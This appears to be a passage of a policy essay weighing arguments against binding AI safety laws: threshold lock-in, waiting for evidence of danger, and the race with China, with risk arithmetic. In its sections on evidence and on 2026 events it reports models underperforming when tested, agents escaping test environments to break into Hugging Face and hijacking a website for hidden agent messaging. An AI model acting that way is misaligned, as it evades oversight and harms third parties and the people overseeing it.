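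The argument is stronger against compute thresholds, and Y Combinator was right that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) calculate in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the computation used to train the most capable models grew 786 million times between 2010 and May 2024, doubling about every six months. At that pace, the largest model two years from now would use about 17 times as much training computation as today's largest, so a threshold set at today's level would no longer single it out. The threshold could also miss dangerous models, since some recent models gain much of their ability from computation they use while answering, after training.

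Legislators have several ways to deal with this.

| Kind of clause | Example | Who can change it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number fixed in the statute | SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The legislature | It goes out of date |
| Required review | SB 53 has a state department recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027 | The legislature, on the department's advice | Legislators ignore the advice |
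| Number an agency can change | The EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The agency lacks skill or gives in to pressure |
| Threshold that moves by itself | Ritchie and colleagues suggest covering models within a factor of ten of the largest | Nobody needs to | Size may stop tracking danger |
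| Outside technical standard | Companies use ISO 27001, a security standard, to help them meet the EU's data protection law | The standards body | Large companies shape the standard |
| Sunset date | The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ran for ten years | The legislature, by renewing it | A useful law lapses |

The last risk is real. Congress let the information-sharing law expire at the end of September 2025 and revived it briefly that November. A sunset date prevents lock-in, but the same slow legislature must then renew a good rule to keep it in force.

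SB 1047 already contained one of these devices. The version lawmakers passed let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. It also left developers to write their own safety protocols and held them to a duty of reasonable care. These provisions answer much of Y Combinator's objection to fixed metrics but strengthen the objection about measurement. Without an agreed standard for careful testing, a developer sued over "reasonable care" can't be sure it has complied. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty as a drawback of general wording, along with higher enforcement costs.

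Standards can supply some of the missing detail. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws should define what companies must achieve, while technical standards, published in numbered versions, define how they show it. The EU's data protection law worked this way. When a new edition of ISO 27001 came out in 2022, European legislators did not have to amend the law. But ISO 27001 certifies how a company manages its security, while an AI standard would have to cover how a model behaves. A model can pass its tests and then respond badly to a prompt that no tester tried, so AI standards would need revision more often than security standards like ISO 27001.

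How quickly a rule becomes outdated also depends on what it regulates. Engineers may replace a training method within a year, but the ability to help someone build a biological weapon will be dangerous whichever method produced it. *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a 2026 review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, notes that he doubts bans on AI techniques, which often have both good and bad uses, and would regulate capabilities instead. The review also mentions that early attempts to regulate cyber activities sometimes went too far.

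### Whether slow laws should start later or earlier

Legal scholars call the inability of law to keep up with technology the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only once the systems were in wide use. In the United Kingdom, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet delivered them. They expected that by the time Britain passed a bill, AI would have advanced at least as far as it had between GPT-4 and o3, two OpenAI models released about two years apart.

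The speed of AI progress is a reason to keep technical details out of statutes, since they will become outdated sooner. It is also a reason to start legislating early. Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. If it does, and it waits for a clear warning before it starts writing a law, the law will arrive several years after the warning.

Whether to pass an imperfect law now or wait for a better one depends on how likely the first law is to get stuck. Suppose the ten percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, one percentage point a year. Legislators could pass an imperfect law now that removes 1 percent of each year's risk, or wait five years for a better law that removes 3 percent. Waiting would lower the total chance of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. Acting now would lower it by 0.20 points if they replaced the imperfect law with the better one after five years, and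 by 0.10 if they never replaced it. Acting now is the better choice as long as the chance of getting stuck is below one half.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the early law removed no risk, or if nearly all the danger came in the second five years, passing it early could only do harm. But the example assumes that legislators who wait will certainly pass the better law on time. If the chance of that were only two in three, waiting would lower the risk by 0.10 points, no more than being stuck with the imperfect law would. Amodei expects very powerful AI within a year or two if present trends continue, so by his forecast much of the danger could come early.

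An agency with legal authority, expert staff and access to company records may take years to set up but will still be useful when the models change, while a test protocol may take a few months to write and be obsolete within a year. Legislators can also start on the agency before anyone knows what the final tests should be, which is why Schuett and colleagues call for building regulators' capacity "urgently" even though they want detailed rules to come later. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests also using the early years to predict the futures that different rules would produce and learn which rules people would accept.

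### Rules that aged badly and rules that changed

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is a clear American case of lock-in. Congress let investigators obtain email without a warrant once a provider had stored it for more than 180 days, at a time when hardly anyone left messages on a provider's computer that long. People later began to keep years of private mail there. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled these warrantless searches unconstitutional, which partly fixed the problem. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate. The outdated clause protected people too little, so weak rules can lock in mistakes as well as strict ones.

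Letting an agency set the details does not guarantee that the rules will keep up with the technology. Amodei complains in the same essay that American and European drug regulators typically take seven to eight years to move a drug candidate through their process, partly because they assume that most candidates fail. He fears that the number of drugs discovered with AI will overwhelm them.

Aviation, which Amodei takes as his model for AI, offers a better precedent. The Federal Aviation Administration used to certify small airplanes against detailed design requirements that suited older technology. Congress ordered a rewrite in 2013. At the end of 2016, about a year late, the agency replaced the requirements with broader safety objectives and agreed to accept standards written by industry committees as a way to meet them. The change went from specific rules to general ones, the opposite of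 the order that Schuett and colleagues expect for AI. The agency also had decades of experience when it loosened the wording, while AI regulators have very little.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of such cases. Researchers easily got around clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell research because the bans stayed fixed while the field changed. Control of early research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms, went better. When some experts feared a catastrophe, research stopped while they assessed the risk, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. According to the article, this may have been good management or simply luck, since nobody could measure the danger beforehand.

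Car exhaust is the usual example of law catching up late. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments required cleaner ones. According to the article, this pattern counts as a success only if the damage does not become sudden or irreversible. A person who fears human extinction from AI can't rely on that. Because legislators can fix a wasteful law ten years later and extinction is permanent, this favors acting early, except where the early law would itself raise the risk.

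### Holding the argument at ten percent

An executive who believes in a ten percent risk can consistently oppose a law that prescribes particular tests, because it may soon remove very little risk and could divert scarce researchers from greater dangers. But to be consistent, the executive must support some binding rule that avoids this problem, such as a duty to publish safety plans, outside audits under standards that an agency can revise, or a power to stop a dangerous release. These rules don't require legislators to know the right test in advance, so lock-in is no reason to oppose all of them.

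The trade groups' letters would fail this test if someone who believed in a ten percent risk had signed them. The Chamber called the requirements premature but didn't name a binding rule that would be timely. SIIA and CTA offered to keep working with a federal institute that had no power over the companies. If measurement is too immature for a law, it is also too immature for companies to assure the public that their models are safe, so a duty to disclose what they do know becomes more useful.

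Amodei's record is largely consistent. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, then supported binding transparency laws in three states, and now supports testing with a power to block releases. But his 2026 proposal is open to his own objection. It would limit the tests and the blocking power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. By the reasoning of his footnote, a fixed list will probably miss one of the biggest risks. He wants the limits because he also fears political favoritism and arbitrary decisions by officials, a serious worry with any agency that can rewrite its own mandate. One remedy would be to let the agency add a danger to the list only after public notice and subject to court review.

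## The argument for waiting until evidence of danger appears

Some opponents could accept a strict law, even one that lets officials stop a release, but only after a finding or event shows that the danger is real and roughly what form it takes. Their objection differs from the fear of lock-in, which is that an early law will be a bad one that legislators never fix. Letting an agency revise the rule should satisfy someone who fears lock-in, but not someone who doesn't yet see why the rule is needed. Anyone who opposes a rule only because the evidence is missing ought to support it once the evidence arrives.

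California politicians used this argument against SB 1047 in 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Governor Newsom from Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

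Among AI executives, Amodei has given the fullest version of this argument. He expected the transparency rules that Anthropic supported to produce test results and incident reports, which would show lawmakers where to aim stricter rules later. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that much stronger action might become necessary but would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone then had. Frazier (2026), who runs an AI law program at the University of Texas, welcomed this in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* as a rebuke to the "vibes-based policymaking" he had seen in state capitals. He wants regulators to step in only for proven risks at the frontier.

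### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The report is a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organizations helped to guide, and it takes no side on policy. It explains that evidence comes slowly because developers keep to themselves much of what they know about problems during training and their models' results on internal tests.

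The tests have also become less reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and in experiments some have performed below their true ability when tested. A government that waits for a test to reveal a dangerous ability could therefore act too late, even if testers do their jobs well.

The review's first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that some risk-management schemes trigger safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while others require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A government that adopted the first kind would let developers release a model while nobody knows whether it is dangerous, and one that adopted the second would not. Opponents of early rules prefer the first because most fears about new technologies turn out to be exaggerated. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe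 at ten percent has less reason to rely on that pattern.

Whether waiting is reasonable also depends on the kind of evidence required. A test can reveal an ability before anyone misuses it, and a warning event can reveal the danger in a mild form. Lofgren's letter, read literally, was a request for evidence of mass casualties, which might not exist until people had died. An executive who believes in a ten percent risk can't reasonably wait for that evidence before accepting binding rules.

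### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment names its trigger in advance. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

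His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire, his term for the capability that triggers the commitment, is a model's ability to coach a malicious novice well enough to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In a note he suggests that the novice might have a college education but no relevant expertise, about $50,000 and six months, and that a substantial chance might mean above 10 percent. If a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help. The developer must also guard the model's parameters so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release or store the model.

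Deciding whether a model has reached the tripwire is hard. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, and compare them with novices who had only the laboratory. Nobody can run it, because participants who succeeded would have made a weapon. Testers can use a harmless substitute that poses similar laboratory problems, but that takes time and money. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, to learn which steps advice helps with most. Most often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these probably can't coach a novice, but a good score doesn't prove that it can. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests suggest the model is getting close to the tripwire.

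The scheme is appealing because people who disagree about how likely the danger is can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year thinks the safeguards will arrive soon, and someone who thinks it will never appear expects the commitment to require little more than the tests. Transformer, an AI news site, noted that academics who want "evidence-based" AI policy had proposed something very similar, a blueprint that matches possible developments to policy responses.

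A legislature can also write the condition into a statute. Karnofsky expects that regulators will eventually have to enforce such commitments, because companies won't keep voluntary ones when large profits are at stake. Under a conditional law, the strict duties apply once a model reaches the tripwire, without a new bill. The lack of evidence is therefore a reason to make the law conditional, not a reason to have no law. Opponents can still object that nobody knows how to define the tripwire. This is a form of the lock-in argument, and letting an agency set and revise the tripwire answers much of it. In 2024 Karnofsky thought it was too early to prescribe specific commitments, but he imagined that the practices might be mature enough for regulation in about two years, which would be late 2026.

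He acknowledges that the important dangers may be ones nobody has listed, that some harms build up through many small incidents without ever crossing a set threshold, and that the commitments may not be ready in time if AI advances quickly.

People can also raise the threshold for danger as AI approaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes this charge by imagining a commitment from 2020 that would have required a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behavior or pretended to share its developers' aims. The paper argues that models have since met, or nearly met, all of the commitment's conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. This argument relies on hindsight, since no company signed such a commitment in 2020, and a careful author might have set the threshold higher. But nobody can check whether a threshold has moved unless someone wrote it down and dated it.

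### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues mainly object that opponents ask for evidence while resisting the rules that would produce it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer does it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports are how a government learns what the risks are.

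They list 15 such measures, including protection for whistleblowers and a duty to document how a system can be shut down. In February 2025 they counted nine as fully in place in the European Union and only one in the United States, a federal AI institute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, also started from the evidence dilemma and explored public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents. Amodei's policy of starting with transparency rests on the same reasoning.

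Their second objection is that the existing evidence is biased. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. Companies also have a legal motive not to record dangers, since lawyers commonly advise them that an engineer's worried email could end up in front of a jury. Making stricter rules depend on evidence of danger can add to this motive, because a company that looks for such evidence may bring the rules on itself.

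They also point to industries that asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco is unfair to some AI executives. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco companies were denying a harm that scientists had measured. Amodei is publicly warning of a harm that hasn't happened yet. An executive's motive for opposing binding rules also doesn't settle whether the evidence of danger is strong enough to justify them.

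Casper and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that 15 duties would be too heavy, and they reply that major developers had already promised to carry out the most burdensome ones. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules, and they reply that it would do so only by persuading lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. The second reply is convincing. The first is weaker, because a duty can still take up scarce safety researchers' time even if a company has promised to do the work. Neither reply shows that a government should adopt pre-deployment approval before evidence of danger appears, and the distinction they draw leaves that question open.

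### The odds that a better rule arrives in time

Suppose a strict rule passed today would remove a share r of the risk. A rule passed after the evidence appears would be better aimed and remove a larger share, R, but it would take effect before the catastrophe only with probability w. On average, waiting removes w × R, so waiting is better when

w × R > r

If a rule adopted now would cut the risk by a tenth and a later rule would cut it by three tenths, waiting reduces the expected risk more only if the chance that the later rule arrives in time is more than one third. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, acting now lowers it to 9 percent. Waiting lowers it to 7 percent if the later rule arrives in time and leaves it at 10 percent if it doesn't.

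The probability w is easy to overestimate because three things must all happen. A warning must come before the catastrophe, lawmakers must respond with a good law, and the law must take effect soon enough. If each step has a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier steps happened, w is about 34 percent and waiting is barely better than acting now. If each has a 60 percent chance, w is about 22 percent and acting now is clearly better.

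Governments can also pass the first rule now and replace it with the better one when the evidence allows. That way, they keep the smaller benefit even if they never pass the second rule. The table shows the average share of the risk that each policy removes.

| Chance that the better rule arrives in time (w) | Act now and stop there | Wait for the better rule | Act now and replace the rule later |
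|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| 33% | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 24% | 26% |

Doing both beats either policy alone unless the first rule blocks the second, for instance because legislators think they have solved the problem. If passing the first rule lowers the chance of getting the second from w to w′, doing both is still better than waiting as long as

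r + w′ × (R − r) > w × R

If the chance of getting the better rule by waiting (w) is 50 percent, waiting is the better choice only if passing the first rule lowers that chance (w′) below 25 percent. The margin is smaller for a weaker first rule. A transparency rule that removed only 1 percent of the risk would be worse than waiting if it lowered the chance from 50 percent to below 48 percent. But a transparency rule can also raise the chance by producing evidence of danger. If it raised the chance from 50 to 60 percent, the two rules together would remove about 18 percent of the risk on average, compared with 15 percent for waiting. Almost all of the gain would come from making the better rule more likely.

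California offers some evidence that a light rule does not always stop legislators from adding to it. SB 53 had been in force for about eight months when Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

The overall probability of catastrophe multiplies both sides of these inequalities, so it cancels out. It does matter when waiting saves money or time. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent sees a nine in ten chance that the strict rule will prove unnecessary, and waiting avoids some of the expense and delay. But by the earlier arithmetic, even a rule that delays AI by a year and so leads to 6 million deaths breaks even if it removes less than 1 percent of a 10 percent extinction risk. If the rule would remove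 anything like 10 percent of that risk, waiting saves little in comparison, so someone who puts the risk at 10 percent has to defend waiting mainly by arguing that the later rule will be much better and will probably come in time.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's request

In an essay published on 10 June 2026, Amodei argued that the evidence had appeared, writing that AI's risks had become undeniable "in the last few months". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities he thought could disrupt finance, infrastructure and national security. He asked for mandatory outside testing and government power to block or reverse a release.

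He had described the trigger only in general terms. In January he had called biology the most serious danger and thought the time for a targeted law on biological weapons might be approaching. He mentioned cyberattacks only briefly, because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Five months later, the trigger was a cyber risk. The June essay doesn't mention any earlier promise to support a blocking power once a model had a particular capability.

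The rule he asked for also goes beyond the evidence he cited. Mythos showed a danger in cybersecurity, but the blocking power would also cover the other three dangers on his list. He says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. If a rule had to wait for evidence of each danger it covered, only a rule on cyberattacks would have been justified. His broader request is still reasonable if Mythos made his other forecasts more credible. But he also writes that he and others had seen for years where the trend was heading, and that most policymakers were hard to convince. Mythos probably changed policymakers' minds more than his own, so he was waiting partly for a chance to get the law passed.

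His support followed the evidence within months, but it is more doubtful that a law can follow in time. He forecasts that very powerful AI may arrive before Congress can finish a law, and he worries that current policy is already at least a year behind. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. No federal bill had become law by November. By his own forecasts, w is therefore low if legislators start writing the law only after the trigger.

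A conditional law passed in 2025 would have given the government its power as soon as a model like Mythos appeared. Amodei could reply that Congress would have rejected such a law. He may be right, but in that case the obstacle was political opposition rather than a lack of evidence.

He now describes another stage, in which the most powerful systems resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes and need harsher measures. He doesn't say what evidence would show that this stage has begun, and he says we shouldn't "get ahead of ourselves". If Congress again waits until the danger is plain to start work, the same delay will follow at a stage when he thinks AI could threaten all of humanity.

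### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI's evidence came from its own models. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these events triggered any duty to disclose under SB 53, and that OpenAI revealed its own incident voluntarily.

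On 21 August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It went further on 9 September, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and wrote that Congress should act before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

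OpenAI does not seem to have named this trigger in advance either. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described the announcement as a reversal and reported that the company had lobbied against some of the state bills it now endorses. According to NDTV, OpenAI had earlier complained that states were writing AI rules when Congress should do it, which is a different objection from a lack of evidence. Lehane says OpenAI reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. Changing its mind after this summer's events was sensible, but the company gave its reason afterwards, so it doesn't help anyone predict which event would move it next time.

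OpenAI asked for a stronger state law about a month after the July break-in and for national rules less than two months after it, but the first warning signs had come much earlier. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication earlier in the year. In the spring they had hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. Company officials learned of this weeks before the public did and kept quiet. This is the selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues had warned about, and it means that a company can delay an evidence trigger by not disclosing what it knows.

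The new rules could not have come quickly. California legislators must pass ordinary bills by 31 August in even-numbered years, so the company's first request left them ten days. A bill from the 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the break-in. OpenAI announced its support for SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them, so the endorsement probably made little difference. Congress had about three months before it was due to adjourn. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January must start again.

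OpenAI's first request also shows how a rule written after an event can fit that event too closely. In August, the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". That wording fits the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not have covered the hijacked German website if the agents took nothing confidential from it. In September, Lehane's wording also covered altering or destroying another organization's protected systems.

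He ended by rejecting the argument for waiting, writing that "the greater risk now is waiting too long" to take a first step. He now thinks an imperfect rule today is better than the chance of a better one later. The events of 2026 partly support him. Warnings came before any catastrophe, and two companies responded to them within months, but Congress passed no law, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord.

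### What waiting requires at ten percent

An executive who believes in a ten percent risk can consistently oppose a strict rule until there is more evidence, but has to say beforehand what evidence would be enough. Otherwise nobody can distinguish the position from permanent opposition, and the executive may come to demand stronger evidence without noticing. A usable trigger specifies an ability or event, the test or report that would reveal it, and the rule the executive would then support. A company that already has such triggers in its safety plan could state which law it would back when one is met.

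An executive who wants to wait for evidence must also support rules that produce it. Someone who rejects a transparency rule because nobody has proved the danger is refusing a way to find out, and is making it less likely that the better rule will come in time. A transparency rule might still be wrong for another reason, such as a clause that exposes security weaknesses, but not because evidence is missing. Anthropic's earlier position was strongest on this point, because the company supported transparency laws in three states while it waited. It was in effect following the policy of adopting a light rule now and replacing it later, although it did not ask for a law that already included the trigger for the later rule.

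Finally, the executive must think that warnings will probably come before the catastrophe. How likely that is depends on the kind of catastrophe. Criminals are likely to use AI for many small cyberattacks before a devastating one succeeds. The first successful attack with an engineered pathogen could be the catastrophe itself. The break-ins of 2026 were warnings about loss of control, but a more capable model might hide its behavior until people could no longer stop it. Someone whose ten percent comes mostly from engineered pandemics or deceptive AI should therefore rely on tests of what models can do instead of incidents, and should set the trigger well below the dangerous level because the tests are unreliable.

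One common argument for waiting is that the risk can't be estimated. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, hold that estimating the probability of disaster from advanced AI "is not meaningful" because there are no past cases to calibrate it, so they can consistently ask for evidence. An executive who has publicly put the chance at ten percent or more can't consistently make this argument, because they have already made an estimate, presumably for reasons that are themselves evidence.

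## The argument that rules would hand the lead to China

A person can believe that the danger is real and that a proposed rule is well drafted, yet oppose the rule because it binds only American companies. If it slows them down, a Chinese developer may build the most powerful AI first. The rule would then lower the risk in the United States but raise it elsewhere, and the total risk might increase.

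Some people who warn about China mean that rules would make American companies lose customers, and some mean that the American military would lose its edge. Others mean that a catastrophe is more likely if a Chinese developer leads, and only this last claim directly concerns the risk of catastrophe. Lost sales are just a cost, and the earlier arithmetic showed how large a cost must be to outweigh even a small cut in a ten percent risk.

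The military claim is harder to classify. A country far ahead in AI might attack or coerce others, which some people would count as a catastrophe. But anyone who makes the claim has to explain how a lead in AI becomes military dominance. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* why a small advantage in models should matter more than manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it.

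### Who has used the argument

American executives warned about China well before anyone had drafted an AI safety law. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

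OpenAI used the argument against state laws in general. On 13 March 2025 it sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan that, by Transformer's count, mentioned China more than 30 times. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, partly so that China would not benefit from American companies "having to comply with overly burdensome state laws". If OpenAI had been worried only about the burden of many different state laws, it could have asked for a single binding federal law.

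Altman made a similar case in person on 8 May 2025, at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Two years earlier he had asked senators for a licensing agency. When senators asked at this hearing how such a process would help the country win, he said that prior government approval would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). He said the United States had "not a huge amount of time" before China caught up, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Tech Policy Press reported that he also saw little need for a much milder measure, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards. "I don't think we need it," he said, though he added that it could be helpful. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

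The race argument gives Altman a much stronger reason to oppose approval, which can delay a release for months, than to doubt the need for standards. The institute's standards are usually voluntary, so they could hardly make a company lose its lead.

At the same hearing, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, made the commercial version of the argument, saying the race would go to the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Huang's company, Nvidia, makes a related claim against export controls, a different kind of binding rule that limits which chips it can sell to China. Transformer quotes Nvidia calling the controls "misguided" and saying that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". A safety rule for AI developers would not restrict those sales, so Nvidia's complaint is not a reason to oppose such a rule.

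Trump's administration had talked of a race since 2025, and in September 2026 he used the idea himself to reject a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Scott Bessent, his Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Neither man explained in these remarks what the winner would get, and the winning country would also lose if its AI escaped its control.

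### When a rule raises the total risk

Whether a rule backfires depends on five quantities:

- s is the chance that a Chinese developer leads without the rule.
- d is the amount that the rule adds to that chance.
- qA is the risk of catastrophe if an American developer leads.
- qB is the risk if a Chinese developer leads.
- k is the number of percentage points by which the rule cuts qA.

The total risk is an average over who leads:

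Without the rule: (1 − s) × qA + s × qB

With the rule: (1 − s − d) × (qA − k) + (s + d) × qB

The rule lowers the total when

(1 − s − d) × k > d × (qB − qA)

The left side is the safety gained if an American developer still leads, and the right side is the risk added by cases where the rule causes America to lose the lead.

Suppose a Chinese developer has a 20 percent chance of leading, a rule raises that to 25 percent, and the risk is 10 percent under an American leader and 20 percent under a Chinese one. Without the rule, the total risk is 12 percent. The rule lowers the total if it cuts the risk under an American leader by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If it cuts that risk by two points, it raises the total only if it adds more than about 13 points to the Chinese developer's chance of leading.

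The table gives the largest d, in percentage points, that a rule can cause without raising the total risk. It keeps s at 20 percent and qA at 10 percent.

| Cut in the American risk (k) | Chinese risk 12% | Chinese risk 20% | Chinese risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 points | 40 | 13 | 3.8 |

A strict rule can justify losing more of the lead over China than a light rule can. Opponents therefore need to estimate how much safety each rule would add and how much delay it would cause.

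They also need a reason to think that qB is higher than qA. If the feared disaster is an AI that escapes human control, the leader's nationality matters only through its effect on how careful the developer is. There is some evidence that Chinese companies are less careful, since they tend to rush their models out while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep theirs internal for months. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company. If the feared disaster is a permanent dictatorship, the gap between qB and qA could be very large, so someone who most fears that has a stronger race argument than someone who most fears extinction.

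Some Chinese researchers make the same argument in reverse. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab. Liu wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the models anyway, and that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. On that view, he has reason to oppose Chinese rules. If both countries reason this way, neither will slow down alone, even if both would be safer slowing down together.

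### How many months a rule would cost

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". His estimate gives a rough value for d if we assume that losing the whole lead would raise a Chinese developer's chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, and that each month lost counts equally. With a lead of six and a half months, a month's delay adds about 4.6 percentage points. A rule that cut the American risk from 10 to 8 percent could then delay American developers by nearly three months before it did more harm than good, and one that cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points could delay them by about five days.

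The race argument is therefore at its weakest against a transparency rule, because a company can do the paperwork while its engineers keep training.

Testing and approval can take months, so the size of the American lead matters a great deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that the best Chinese models are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't draw on American work. The labs do this partly by distillation, training their models on the answers of American ones. They also buy data and training tasks cheaply months after American labs have paid full price, and they pick up ideas and sometimes stolen secrets. The article calls all of this drafting, a term for cyclists saving effort by riding behind the leader.

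Chinese labs draw on American models once they are released, so if American labs hold each finished model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese labs have to wait for it as well. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI to do AI research would erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. This weakens Altman's 2025 objection, because approval before release is the kind of rule that would let China gain least. Requiring approval would hurt the companies' sales, but according to ChinaTalk, the lost revenue might not go to Chinese labs.

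These estimates are uncertain. The 13-month figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which calculated the lead the top American labs should have with roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, then estimated from scarce evidence that distillation lets Chinese labs close about half of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the computing advantage at about ten to one. Chinese labs also seem to be closest in software engineering, the most important skill for using AI to build better AI, so an average gap may overstate the lead that matters most. If American labs block distillation, holding a model back will no longer slow China much, but the American lead should grow, leaving more time for testing.

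Nobody has cleanly measured how much safety rules slow AI developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that companies say well-designed governance can streamline their work. It also cites a 2017 review of environmental rules, which found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small, but that is weak evidence about a race in which the lead is six months. The pace of AI progress since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 is more relevant, and Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer. That doesn't prove the law didn't slow developers, but a slowdown large enough to lose a six-month lead should have been noticeable.

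China regulates its own developers too. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. For public chatbots, this is closer to pre-deployment approval than anything in American federal law, and Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier while complying with it. However, the assessments deal largely with political content and don't cover models that a company uses only internally. China's example shows that a country can require checks before release and still compete, but not that testing for loss of control would be as little of a burden.

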